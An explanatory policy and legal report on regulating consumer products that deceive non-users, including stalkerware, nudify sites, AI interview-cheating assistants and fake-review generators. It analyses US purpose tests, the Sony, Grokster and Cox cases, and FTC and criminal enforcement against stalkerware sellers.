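# Regulating consumer AI products built to deceive people who are not their users

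## Who is deceived, and why ordinary consumer law misses it

Consumer protection law deals mainly with sales between two parties. If a seller describes a product falsely and a buyer relies on the description, the buyer or a regulator has a claim. Some software harms people other than the buyer. It lets buyers secretly read a partner's messages, turn a classmate's photo into a fake nude, or pass off an AI's answers as their own in a job interview. The seller described the product accurately and the buyer got what was described, but the person harmed took no part in the sale. Regulators, prosecutors, app stores and payment firms have all tried to stop such products, usually with laws and company policies written for other problems.

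Catwatchful, an Android app, is a typical case. Its maker marketed it for monitoring children and claimed that it was "invisible and cannot be detected". According to Malwarebytes' *Catwatchful "child monitoring" app exposes victims' data*, once the app is installed on someone's phone, it uploads that person's photos, messages and live location to a dashboard for the customer, who can also listen through the microphone and look through either camera. The app's rough scale is public only because its security was poor. The researcher Eric Daigle found its database exposed, with the email addresses and plain-text passwords of more than 62,000 customers and data from 26,000 victims' phones.

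The seller told the truth about the app's most important feature, its ability to stay hidden, and the user who paid for the app understood its purpose. The phone belonged to a third party, meaning a person whom a product misleads, monitors or depicts and who did not choose to use it.

### Four families of product

Catwatchful is stalkerware, software sold to consumers for secretly monitoring another person's phone or computer. It deceives the phone's owner by staying hidden from her, and it has to stay hidden because it stops working for its buyer once she finds it.

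The second family fakes a person's likeness. A nudify tool is an app, website or bot that turns a photo of a real person into a fake nude or sexual image. The woman in the picture knows she never posed for it, so the only people deceived are viewers who take it for real, and sometimes there are none. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found users of the imageboard 4chan posting photos with instructions for how others should undress the subject, so everybody in the thread knew the result was fake. On X, users replied publicly to women's own pictures with similar requests to Grok, xAI's chatbot, so anyone who scrolled up could see how the image was made. The institute's search for such requests returned more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026. A common motive in this material was public humiliation, which doesn't require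 anyone to believe the picture. A rule that applies only when someone is deceived would therefore miss much of the abuse.

Voice clones and live face swaps belong to the same family but deceive in the plain sense. A cloned voice can persuade a father that his daughter is on the line asking for money, and a face swap can make a stranger look like someone familiar on a video call. Both the person copied and the person fooled are third parties. In hiring, *Is Using AI in a Job Interview Cheating?* (Rumage, 2026) describes candidates who use filters and deepfakes to disguise themselves or impersonate somebody else. There are no good counts of how often this happens. A survey by the hiring platform Greenhouse, summarised in CPA Practice Advisor's *70% of Hiring Managers Say They Trust AI*, found that 36% of US job seekers had used AI to alter their appearance, voice or background in a video interview.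 That figure doesn't measure impersonation, because it includes people who only tidied their background, and 59% of those who had altered something wanted to look more professional.

A hidden assistant gives its user AI answers during an interview, exam or call without the other side seeing it. The best-known one is Cluely. Chungin "Roy" Lee, then a student at Columbia University, built a tool named Interview Coder to help software engineers pass technical interviews, and posted a video showing how he had used it to win an internship offer from Amazon. Columbia suspended him at the end of March 2025. Three weeks later, Lee announced $5.3 million in seed funding for the tool, now renamed Cluely and promoted with a wider promise to let users "cheat on everything" (Morris, 2025, *Columbia student, who was suspended over his AI job interview cheating tool*). Cluely reads the user's screen, listens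 to the conversation and shows answers in a window that the other participants cannot see. It cost $20 a month or $100 a year at launch.

The marketing was candid and provocative. The launch video, described in 404 Media's *The Man Who Wants AI to Help You Cheat on Everything*, shows Lee bumbling through a date while a panel between him and the woman supplies facts about her interests and coaches him on what to say. He later said that dates were not a real use of the product. He also argued that the tool would stop seeming like cheating once enough people had it. Investors liked the approach. In June 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published *Building Cluely* (Kim, Torenberg and Lee, 2025), a conversation in which two of its partners and Lee discussed virality as the company's "moat". It put the money raised at $15 million in ten weeks.

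Lee did tell one conventional lie. StrictlyVC's *Anthropic to Pentagon See You in Court* reported that in March 2026 he admitted giving TechCrunch a false figure of $7 million in annual recurring revenue the summer before. *Cluely CEO Roy Lee Admits Lying About $7M Revenue Numbers Last Year* (Speak, 2026) reports that by then the company had moved its branding towards note-taking for business meetings. That makes it a dual-use product, with both honest and deceptive uses, and a harder target for regulators than it was in April 2025.

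A hidden assistant misleads the interviewer, the examiner or the customer on the call, and honest competitors lose out too. This doesn't always require a specialised product. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *South Korean candidate secretly used AI during professional exams* that Han Won-seok scored 159 out of 160 in South Korea's national tax exam with the help of a pinhole camera and a concealed earpiece, which hid what he was doing. He later confessed to using AI.

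Tools in the fourth family fabricate statements, including customer reviews, receipts and screenshots of messages. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a complaint against Rytr, an AI writing service that had a feature for generating customer reviews. The agency said the reviews included specific details the user had never supplied. Fake reviews mislead shoppers, fake receipts mislead employers or insurers, and fake messages mislead whoever reads them and harm the person whose name is on them.

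### Why consumer law fits badly

The main US consumer statute, the Federal Trade Commission Act, bans "unfair or deceptive" commercial practices. The FTC, which enforces the act, said in 1983 that it considers a claim, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their choice about the product. The core test in the European Union's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices is similarly whether a trader is likely to lead the average consumer into a transaction they would not otherwise have made. Catwatchful's customer wanted an invisible monitoring app and bought one. The owner of the monitored phone made no choice about the product, and the seller never communicated with her.

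The same problem weakens enforcement, because consumer agencies learn of many wrongs through complaints. Satisfied customers have no reason to complain, and third parties who don't know about the software can't. A refund, the usual remedy, would go to the person who did the spying. Third parties also can't just stop using the product, as a customer could. Kaspersky's *Half of adults have experienced tech-enabled abuse, but most don't recognize it* (2026) advises people who suspect stalkerware not to remove it immediately, because removal may alert the abuser and increase the danger.

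Ordinary false-advertising law can still apply to these tools, but it protects the customer rather than the person being deceived. Cluely and its rivals advertise that other participants cannot detect them, even when the user shares a screen. Interviewers do catch candidates using AI. Cristina Flaschen, founder of the software company Pandium, told Rumage that she had seen AI-generated text reflected in a candidate's glasses. If a tool's window did show up on a shared screen, its customer could complain that the advertising was false, and winning would entitle the customer to a tool that hides better. Catwatchful's leaked passwords could support a similar claim, which would protect customers from the seller's carelessness but would not restrict the monitoring itself.

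Consumer law is best suited to fabricated reviews, since the shoppers who read them are consumers in the ordinary sense and the FTC has had a rule against fake reviews since 2024. The harder question is whether the firm that supplied the generator is liable for what its customers post. The FTC can also use the US statute's ban on "unfair" practices, which requires injury but not deception, and it has done so against stalkerware sellers. Prosecutors have also used laws outside consumer protection, as they did against the founder of the monitoring program pcTattletale.

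### What a product depends on

None of these sellers works alone. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) draws on more than a hundred sources to sort the technology behind AI-made intimate images into 11 categories. Training datasets, AI models and user interfaces produce the images, and distribution channels spread them. People find the tools through online communities, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores. Developer platforms and other critical service providers keep the tools running, and payment processors collect the payments. According to the paper, laws and campaigns target different parts of this system without a shared map, so when one app is taken down, another replaces it.

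A shorter chain covers all four families: code or model, host, app store, payment, advertising and search, and device. A nudify website typically starts from a general open-weight image model such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Someone then adapts the model for this purpose, commonly with a LoRA, a small add-on file that can teach an image model to reproduce one person's face or body from a handful of photographs. Researchers cited by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue have found nearly 35,000 downloadable adapted models that reproduce real people's likenesses. The operator rents server space, adds an upload form, gives away one to five images and charges for the rest, often a dollar or less each. Most visitors go straight to the site or arrive through a search engine, and the card logo at the checkout may conceal a cryptocurrency payment.

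Intermediaries are outside firms the seller depends on, such as app stores, card networks, web hosts, advertising platforms and search engines. Most of them have no interest in the deception and some don't know about it, which makes them easier to persuade than the seller.

The last link, the device, matters more for the other families. Someone has to install stalkerware on the third party's phone, which usually takes some time alone with it. On Android, the installer often has to allow apps from "unknown sources" (outside the official store), and Kaspersky lists that setting among the warning signs. A hidden assistant runs on the user's own laptop and must not appear in the picture the video-call software sends.

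How much control anyone has over a product depends on how people get it. A hosted service runs on the seller's computers, and the user reaches it through a browser or a chat window. An app runs on the user's device, though many apps still need the seller's server, as Catwatchful did for its dashboard. An open-source copy is a free version of a product whose code or model anyone can download, change and run. The operator of a hosted service can change it for everybody at once. In January 2026, Grok's image functions on X first went behind a paywall and then, on 14 January, gained safeguards against undressing edits. Users kept requesting these edits, with more than 15,000 posts in March, but Grok appears to have stopped making them. Nobody can change every open-source copy in this way. Its user can delete the safeguards, pays no one, and needs no host after the download.

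### How many people this involves

The most careful count is of nudify websites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London-based research organisation, conducted the study with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. Its researchers searched Google, Bing and Yahoo for terms such as "nudify", "undress" and "deepfake", followed links from the results, and collected more links from social media posts. They reviewed each site by hand and kept those that let a user upload a photo of a real person and get back a sexualised image or video, including face-swap, image-editing and clothes-changing tools that would do this. They excluded AI companions and pornography generators that mostly invent fictional people. In March 2026 they counted 181 websites, which together averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. The largest had more than 9 million.

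The number is less certain than it looks. The traffic figures are modelled estimates from the analytics company SimilarWeb, which had no data for 21 of the sites. Someone who visits three sites in a month probably counts three times, and a visitor may never make an image. For ethical reasons the researchers didn't generate any images, so they relied on what the sites offered and claimed. The total also leaves out Telegram bots, phone apps, models that people run at home and any site that ordinary searching would not find, so it misses some use. A 2023 count by the research firm Graphika found 34 providers with 24 million visitors in a month. The newer count has five times as many sites but less than twice as many visitors. The two lists followed different rules, so a growth rate calculated from them would mean little.

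The soundest figure on hidden assistants comes from the advisory firm Gartner, which surveyed 2,901 job candidates in the third quarter of 2025. Kohn, a research director there, reports that 13% had used generative AI during an interview. Many had used it for something fairly harmless, such as looking up the company, and 41% had used it to generate answers. If that 41% refers to the group who used AI at all, as it seems to, about 5% of candidates used AI to generate answers. The survey did not establish how many hid it. A poll by Blind, an anonymous networking app for professionals, put secret use among US workers at 20%, but Blind's users are not representative of the workforce. Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026) leads with a British survey in which 92% of employers suspected or confirmed misconduct in recruitment, but that figure includes suspicions and covers much more than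 hidden assistants.

Kaspersky, a security company, reports that stalkerware affected more than 34,000 of its users in 2024 and 2025, and 127,000 over five years. These figures are a minimum, because the company can count only phones it has data on, and the US government barred it from selling its software in the US in 2024. Leaks from sellers suggest a much bigger market. TechRadar's *Huge stalkerware data breach sees 500,000 records leaked by hacktivists* describes 536,000 customer records that a hacker took from one company, Struktura, including customers of the monitoring products uMobix, Geofinder and Peekviewer. That is about four times Kaspersky's five-year worldwide total, though these are records of purchases, so one buyer may appear several times, and a purchase doesn't prove that anyone installed the software.

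## Deciding whether a product is built to deceive

Almost every way of stopping these products starts with deciding whether the product exists to deceive or merely allows deception. Prosecutors charging a stalkerware seller, legislators drafting a ban and app-store reviewers reading a complaint all have to make this decision. A few cases, such as a claim over Catwatchful's leaked passwords, avoid the question. When the action is against the tool itself, the seller usually argues that customers can use it honestly and that a seller can't control those who don't.

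A purpose test is a legal rule that depends on what a product is mainly designed, sold or useful for. In US law, Congress wrote one for bugging devices and another for tools that break copy protection, and judges developed two more in copyright cases. Their wording differs enough that the same product can pass one and fail another.

### The two statutes

Section 2512 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, enacted in 1968, makes it a crime to make, possess, sell or ship a device while knowing, or having reason to know, that its design "renders it primarily useful for the purpose of the surreptitious interception" of calls, conversations or electronic communications. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to show that a customer used the device to spy on anyone. The law may not cover a hidden app that reports only a phone's location, because the app doesn't intercept communications.

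The section also makes it a separate offence to advertise any device in a way that promotes it for secret interception. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions*, an archived guide for prosecutors, treats such an advertisement as illegal even when the device has mostly honest uses, and even when the interception would be lawful because one party to the conversation agreed to it. It cites a 1974 appeals court decision, *United States v. Bast*.

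According to the same guide, Congress in 1968 had in mind devices such as a transmitter shaped like a martini olive and microphones disguised as cuff links, fountain pens or staplers. Congress exempted the directional microphones that broadcasters use at sports events. These also pick up distant speech, but the difference is that they are not disguised. In 2014 prosecutors applied the law to software. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, they arrested the creator of StealthGenie, an app that worked without the phone user's knowledge, and he pleaded guilty to related charges.

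The anti-circumvention rule, section 1201 of the copyright statute, bans trade in tools that defeat digital locks on films, music and software. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems* gives three grounds, any one of which is enough. A tool is illegal if it is "primarily designed or produced for the purpose of circumventing" a lock, if it "has only limited commercially significant purpose or use other than to circumvent" one, or if the seller knowingly markets it for that use. A tool knowingly marketed for breaking locks is therefore illegal even if it was designed for something else, and a tool with little other use is illegal however it is advertised. The rule also covers any "component, or part thereof", so a court can judge one feature separately from the rest of the product.

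### From the Betamax to Cox

Both statutes punish sellers for their own acts. Where no such statute exists, a claimant has to rely on secondary liability, which is legal responsibility for someone else's wrong, such as a customer's. The Supreme Court has worked out the limits of secondary liability mostly in copyright cases.

In *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1984 and usually known as the Betamax case, Universal and Disney sued Sony because owners of its video recorder were taping their programmes. They sought money from Sony and an order stopping sales, but nothing from the owners. Surveys of several hundred owners showed that most people taped a programme to watch it once, later, though many had also built up libraries of tapes. Sports events made up about 7.3% of all recording, and the leagues testified that they didn't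 mind.

In Sony v. Universal, the Supreme Court borrowed a rule from patent law, under which selling an ordinary article with substantial lawful uses doesn't make the seller responsible for buyers who misuse it. The Betamax video recorder was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", so Sony was not liable, even though it knew that some customers would infringe.

Twenty-one years later, the Court heard a case against companies that had done more than know about their customers' infringement. Grokster and StreamCast gave away file-sharing software, and the film studio MGM and other copyright holders sued them. A statistician working for the studios found that nearly 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted works. The two companies argued that the software's lawful uses protected them, as lawful taping had protected Sony. The Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Souter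 wrote in the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, that anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement, whatever lawful uses the device has. Clear statements or other active steps must show that object. This form of liability, called inducement, also requires proof that customers actually infringed.

The Court declined to say how much honest use is "substantial", and six justices split evenly on the question in two opinions. Justice Breyer noted that the studios' own expert left about 10% of files as apparently lawful, close to the roughly 9% of Betamax recording that copyright owners had authorised. He thought this was enough because lawful file-sharing was likely to grow. Justice Ginsburg thought the companies had offered little evidence of lawful use beyond anecdotes, and that even a large number of lawful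 copies could be trivial compared with the total.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), decided on 25 March, concerned a company much less directly involved in the wrongdoing. Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony Music and other music companies hired MarkMonitor to trace illegal copying to particular internet addresses, and over about two years MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices. Cox warned subscribers after the second notice, then suspended them, and might cut them off after 13 notices. In that period it terminated 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified.

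The music companies sued over 10,017 works, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. An appeals court threw out the damages and the finding that Cox was responsible because it profited from the copying. It upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to the infringement by continuing to serve subscribers it knew were infringing.

All nine justices rejected that conclusion. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for contributing only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. He held that a claimant can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement, as in Grokster, or that the service is tailored to infringement, meaning it is "not capable of 'substantial' or 'commercially significant' noninfringing uses". Internet access plainly has such uses, and Cox had discouraged copying, so knowing about the infringement and doing too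 little to prevent it did not make Cox liable.

A 1998 law protects internet providers that cut off repeat infringers. The music companies also argued that this protection would be pointless if providers faced no liability in the first place. Thomas answered that the law creates defences and doesn't itself make anyone liable.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting the routes to liability to two. She would have kept the older common-law wrong of aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, can be liable for the shooting without having wanted it. Cox knew much less, because a notice identified only a connection, and the person using it might have been anyone in a household, a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password,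 or one of the thousands of customers of a smaller provider that bought its access from Cox.

She also pointed out that, under the majority's rule, a provider could knowingly sell a connection to a company whose website hosts only pirated works and face no liability. If courts extended the rule to nudify sites, a web host that knowingly serves one would be in much the same position.

*Cox* interprets copyright law, so it doesn't bind a court applying section 2512, the consumer protection statutes or a state's law on intimate images. The majority relied on the Copyright Act's silence about secondary liability and on the Court's earlier copyright decisions. The opinion will still persuade some judges, because Thomas also relied on the broader principle that when Congress wants secondary liability, it ordinarily provides for it expressly. Defendants can quote that principle under any federal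 statute that doesn't mention secondary liability.

A guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), predicts that defendants in trademark cases will try this. Crouch (2026) notes in *Knowledge Isn't Enough* that the two routes match those in the patent statute, so they already exist outside copyright. Sotomayor's own examples also come from outside copyright. In 2023 the Court refused to hold social media platforms liable for a terrorist attack, and in 2025 it refused to hold gun manufacturers liable for cartel violence, in both cases because general knowledge of misuse didn't prove intent. In almost any field, then, a claimant who wants to hold a toolmaker liable for what its customers do needs evidence of intent.

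### What proves purpose

Advertising is the easiest evidence to collect and often the strongest. An advertisement can count as evidence even if it never reaches the public. StreamCast drafted one asking where users of Napster, a file-sharing network that record companies had already sued, would go once it closed. The Court said it didn't matter whether such messages had gone out, since their role was to prove the company's aim. Grokster also put hidden codes in its website so that people searching for "Napster" would find it. Disclaimers do little to offset such evidence. The website of the monitoring program pcTattletale warned customers against unlawful use but also boasted of having helped thousands of spouses.

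Concealment is evidence that a product is built to deceive when it works against the third party. Plenty of honest software runs unseen in the background, but a monitoring app without an icon, or an answer window that disappears from a shared screen, is hidden from the person who would object to it. Sellers sometimes disguise the payment too. The Record's *Stalkerware operator pleads guilty in rare prosecution* describes a customer who worried that pcTattletale would appear on her boyfriend's card statement. pcTattletale's owner, Bryan Fleming, offered to bill it as a "generic computer scan".

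A product's default settings help show whom the designer had in mind. A parental app that displays a notice on the child's phone unless someone turns it off differs from one that hides itself once installed, even if both have the same features. Missing safeguards are weaker evidence. In *Grokster*, the companies' failure to develop any filter and their advertising income, which grew with the volume of copying, both strengthened the case against them. But the Court said that the income alone would not justify inferring unlawful intent, and that failing to prevent infringement could not create liability without other evidence of intent.

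Customer support replies can show what a seller believes its customers are doing. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted in *Grokster* that ordinary technical help and product updates do not create liability by themselves, so the content of the replies matters. Both file-sharing companies in that case had emailed advice to users who had trouble playing copyrighted films.

The share of honest use is the hardest thing to prove. Sony had surveys, and the film studios in the Grokster case paid for a systematic search of the file-sharing network. Sellers tend to offer individual examples, which may not hold up under questioning. One film archivist had declared that he welcomed people sharing his films through Grokster, but when asked under oath what he understood Grokster to be, he said he had no understanding of it. A stalkerware seller can probably find a parent who uses the app on a ten-year-old's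 phone, but that example doesn't show how other customers use it.

The available evidence depends on who is investigating. In a lawsuit, each side can demand the other's internal documents through discovery, which is how the studios obtained StreamCast's emails and draft advertisements. StreamCast's chief technology officer had written that the company wanted to be sued because a lawsuit would put it in the news.

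Police can investigate a seller undercover. In November 2021 an agent of Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency, posed as a marketer and offered to promote pcTattletale for commission. Fleming sent him four banners, one of which called the product the "#1 catch a cheater spy app". Days later the agent posed as a woman who wanted to install it on her boyfriend's phone, and Fleming offered to help. In January 2022 the agent paid $99.99 for a subscription, installed the program on a test phone and confirmed that he could watch it remotely. Fleming's emails, obtained under a warrant in July, contained more requests from customers who wanted to spy on partners. App stores and card networks can't use warrants or discovery, but they can read the advertising, buy the product and see what it hides and from whom.

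### Five products, four tests

Section 2512 is the only one of these tests that applies as written to any of the products below, and stalkerware is the only product it covers without much argument. For the other products, the table keeps the structure of each test but replaces the wrong it addresses with the one relevant to the product: making a sexual image of someone without consent, cheating in an interview or exam, posting an invented review, or impersonating a person. The answers are judgments about typical versions of each product.

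| Product | "Primarily useful" for the wrong | Designed or marketed for it, or little other use | Inducement | Tailored to the wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalkerware sold for catching a spouse | Yes | Yes, by design and marketing | Yes | Unclear, since parents could use the same app |
| Nudify website | Probably | Yes, by design | Depends on its advertising and sample images | Probably |
| Assistant sold as a way to "cheat on everything" | Unclear | Yes, by marketing | Only if the cheating is itself a legal wrong | No |
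| Review generator | Unclear | Possibly, if judged as a separate feature | Only if the seller encourages invented reviews | No |
| General face-swap app | No | No | No | No |

The face-swap app passes all four tests as long as its seller doesn't promote impersonation. The stalkerware fails three tests but might pass the fourth, the "tailored" test. Relying on that test alone is risky because a seller needs to find only one substantial honest use to pass it.

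The hidden assistant's slogan would satisfy the marketing ground of the anti-circumvention rule. The tests based on use would probably not cover the product, because the same software can take notes in a meeting or prompt a salesperson. Inducement looks promising because the seller encouraged cheating so openly, but it requires an underlying legal wrong, such as sharing pirated music. A candidate who reads out an AI's answers may break only the employer's rules.

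The advertising offence in section 2512 is a less obvious route. Cluely listens to the other side of the conversation, and the Justice Department reads *Bast* to mean that advertising a device for secret listening is illegal even when one party consents to the listening. Applying the offence to Cluely would be a stretch, because its slogan promotes hidden answers, not hidden listening.

A nudify site can show the opposite pattern. If it has a plain upload form, no slogans and terms that require the subject's consent, there is little evidence of inducement. But the site still turns photographs of clothed people into nudes, so a test based on design or main use covers it. The operator will reply that adults can upload pictures of themselves, which again raises the question of how much of the use is honest.

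Review generators raise the separate question of how much of the product to judge. Rytr offered reviews as one feature of a writing service, which as a whole has obvious honest uses. If a court can judge "a component, or part thereof", as under the anti-circumvention rule, it can consider whether the review feature alone invents experiences the user never described. Drafters of new bans must also decide whether to cover single features or only whole products.

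The thresholds differ too. If a tenth of a monitoring app's use were honest, Breyer's view could make it capable of substantial lawful use, provided honest use seemed likely to grow. Ginsburg would want much better evidence first. *Cox* adopted the phrase without choosing between their views. Under "primarily useful", a tenth would be weak support for the seller, although section 2512 is worded in terms of the design, so actual use is only evidence of what the design is good for.

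### Two ways of getting it wrong

A test for deceptive design could outlaw a product that also has legitimate uses. If the studios had won in 1984, they would have gained control over the sale of home video recorders. Breyer observed that the video rental business, which the 1984 opinion never mentioned, later grew up around those machines. His larger worry was that inventors can't predict the result if a court weighs good uses against bad ones after the fact. Under copyright law, a wrong guess could cost them up to $30,000 for each work infringed.

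Mistaking an honest product for a deceptive one is hard to detect, because a product that nobody dares to launch generates no complaints. If the product is already on sale, the signs of a mistake are that identifiable honest users protest its removal, that the case against it rests on its features without supporting evidence from advertising or support emails, and that the concealment has an ordinary explanation. For example, a captioning program for a deaf employee might be hidden from a shared screen to avoid covering the slides.

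The opposite error is to clear a deceptive product because its seller has cleaned up the advertising. Fleming was unusual in promoting his program so openly. Malwarebytes' *pcTattletale founder pleads guilty as US cracks down on stalkerware* notes that other sellers present theirs as tools for parents or employers, as Catwatchful's maker did. A rule that relied on advertising claims would mainly catch sellers who were open or careless about their product's purpose.

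A mismatch between what a seller advertises and what it supplies is a sign that a product is built to deceive. A company may now advertise its phone-monitoring app to parents, but the app still hides its icon and customers still contact support about monitoring their boyfriends. Affiliates, who earn commission on sales, may keep using the old pitch after the company drops it, and the company may still buy ads on the old search terms. Cluely's move towards note-taking for meetings raises the same issue, and the useful test is whether the other participants can see that it is running.

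Evidence of how a seller first marketed a product still counts after the seller changes its slogan. In *Grokster*, the trial court limited its ruling to the current versions of the software, but the Supreme Court relied heavily on how the companies had first launched and promoted it. A seller that has truly changed its business can answer such evidence by removing the concealment, which would hurt an honest note-taking or parental product far less than it would hurt a product that customers buy for its concealment.

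## Taking stalkerware sellers to court

Since 2008, US authorities have acted against at least six stalkerware sellers. Federal prosecutors convicted two, the FTC obtained orders against three, and New York's attorney general settled with one. No other type of product that deceives third parties has such a long enforcement record. Most of the software did not use AI, but the cases show how the law handles a consumer product that works against someone who never chose it, and what became of the sellers.

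### The two criminal convictions

Both convictions were under section 2512, the 1968 law against devices designed for secret interception. Prosecutors have to prove the device's purpose, that the defendant knew of it and acted intentionally, and that the device went through the post or across a state or national border. Proving that it crossed a border is easy when a company sells software online.

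The first case concerned StealthGenie, which Hammad Akbar, a Danish citizen living in Lahore, sold through his company InvoCode. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Pakistani Man Indicted for Selling 'StealthGenie' Spyware App*, a customer who had a few minutes alone with someone's phone could then, without touching it again, listen to calls live, read emails and texts, and switch on the microphone to hear any conversation within 15 feet.

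Much of the evidence of purpose came from Akbar's business plan. It described the target market as people who suspected a husband, wife, boyfriend or girlfriend of cheating, or who "just want to monitor them". The website carried testimonials aimed at the same market, which prosecutors alleged were invented. ABA Journal's *Maker of eavesdropping and surveillance app indicted* reports that the indictment estimated that more than 65% of users had probably bought the app to watch a romantic partner. Akbar pleaded guilty, so no court had to decide whether the other users' purposes gave him a defence.

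Akbar lived outside the United States, but he rented space in a data centre in Ashburn, Virginia. On 26 September 2014 a federal judge there authorised the FBI to disable the website temporarily, and agents arrested him in Los Angeles the next day. In November the court fined him $500,000 and sentenced him to time served. VOA reported that it also made him hand over the app's source code. "Had I known I was breaking the law, I would not have done it," he told the court, according to The American Bazaar.

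More than eleven years passed before the next conviction. In June 2021 Homeland Security Investigations began looking into pcTattletale and more than 100 other websites that sold stalkerware. An undercover agent bought a subscription for three devices from Bryan Fleming, which gave prosecutors direct evidence of a sale, and a test phone showed what the software did. It secretly made a video every time the victim used the device, and the customer watched the video on a remote dashboard, according to the plea agreement quoted in CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release*.

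Fleming's marketing made it hard to deny that he knew what the product was for. Besides the banners he sent the agent, he had made a YouTube video about checking on a spouse who might be lying, in which he said, "You put it on their Android phone, they won't be able to see it." He also told the agent by email that more women wanted to catch their men than the other way round, The Record reported, citing the search warrant affidavit.

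Agents arrested Fleming on 7 December 2022 and released him the next day. He pleaded guilty to one count in January 2026, and on 3 April a federal judge in San Diego sentenced him to the one day he had served, a period of supervised release and a $5,000 fine. heise online's *Stalkerware sales treated lightly by US court*, which draws on the court file, reports that he must also forfeit assets connected with the crime and that the sentencing guidelines allowed up to six months in prison.

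The judge would have had to consider any victim's statement about the effects of the crime, but no victim submitted one, and heise online suggests that this may have influenced the sentence. It is unclear from the file how hard investigators tried to find victims. People who never learned that the software was on their phones could not have written to the court, so the secrecy that made the product illegal may also have made the crime look less serious at sentencing.

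Fleming's lawyer told the court that Fleming had not known stalkerware was illegal until his arrest. Akbar had made a similar claim. This is not a defence, because a conviction under section 2512 requires knowledge of what the device is for, not knowledge of the statute. Bitdefender, a security company, found Fleming's claim questionable given how he had advertised.

Two convictions are few compared with the roughly 100 sites in the investigation. Some inquiries may still be open, and *First stalkerware maker prosecuted since 2014 receives no jail time* suggests that more convictions could follow. But Fleming was an unusually easy target because he lived in Michigan, used his own name and advertised to jealous spouses. Eva Galperin, the director of cybersecurity at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Record that many sellers operate from abroad, out of reach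 of American authorities. Prosecutors can charge a foreign seller, but they can't try one without an arrest or extradition. They could arrest Akbar because he was in Los Angeles, and they could shut down his website because he had rented an American server. A seller who stays out of the United States and avoids American servers can break section 2512 for years at little personal risk.

### Unfairness to someone who bought nothing

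The FTC can act without proving a crime or any intent to harm. Under a definition Congress added to the FTC Act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or to competition. The definition doesn't require the injured consumer to be the seller's customer, so the FTC can use it to protect third parties.

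The agency took that view even in its first case, in 2008, when it called the people whose computers the software monitored "consumer victims". Its 2021 complaint against SpyFone, a phone-monitoring company, distinguished the "purchaser" from the "device user" whose activities the purchaser secretly watched, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center noted in a comment on the case (EPIC, 2021).

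The facts of the SpyFone case closely fit the three conditions. The app showed its customer the other person's location, messages and photos, and one version could take pictures and record calls. Customers could also send texts that appeared to come from the phone's owner. Installing the app meant disabling some of the phone's protections, which left the owner more exposed to hackers. In August 2018, an intruder got into the company's server and reached photos, audio recordings and locations belonging to about 2,200 people. The owner could hardly avoid any of this, because the only trace of the app was an entry in the phone's settings named "System Service".

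The seller's best argument is that its app has benefits, since some parents and employers have good reasons to monitor a phone. Andrew Smith, then director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, conceded this in 2019 when the agency acted against another seller, Retina-X, but said that apps designed to run secretly were "uniquely suited to illegal and dangerous uses". A parent can get most of the benefit from an app that the child can see. The extra value of secrecy alone therefore has to outweigh the injury, and it is much smaller than the value of monitoring in general.

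As the FTC later summarised the charge, SpyFone sold secret monitoring products without taking reasonable steps to ensure that customers used them lawfully. The FTC did not allege that selling monitoring software is always unfair, and under its theory a seller could stay in business by checking its customers or making the software visible. The other two charges in the complaint were ordinary deception. SpyFone had promised its customers reasonable security, and after the breach it falsely told them it was working with security firms and the police.

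No contested trial has tested the theory on stalkerware. iTnews' *Keylogger spyware ordered off the market* reports that a federal court in the 2008 case accepted, at an early stage, that consumers "have likely suffered" substantial injury from the software, but the parties settled before trial. The later cases ended in consent orders, which are settlements with a regulator that bind a company without an admission of guilt. These orders don't bind other sellers, so another seller could still argue in court that the FTC has read the statute too broadly, though the statute's wording would give that argument little support.

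### From a visible icon to a ban

The terms the FTC obtained became stricter with each case. CyberSpy Software, a Florida company, sold a program called RemoteSpy as a "100% undetectable" way to "Spy on Anyone. From Anywhere." The FTC said the company taught customers to disguise the program as a photo attached to an email. When the recipient opened the attachment, the program installed itself silently, recorded every keystroke, including passwords, and captured images of the screen. Customers read what it collected on CyberSpy's website.

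After a complaint from EPIC, the FTC sued CyberSpy in November 2008. The court ordered the company to stop selling the program and to disconnect the servers that held the stolen information. One of the FTC's claims used the doctrine of means and instrumentalities, under which it can be unlawful to supply others with the tools for deception. CyberSpy had given its customers the program and instructions for deceiving the person who opened the fake photo, though it had not lied to that person itself.

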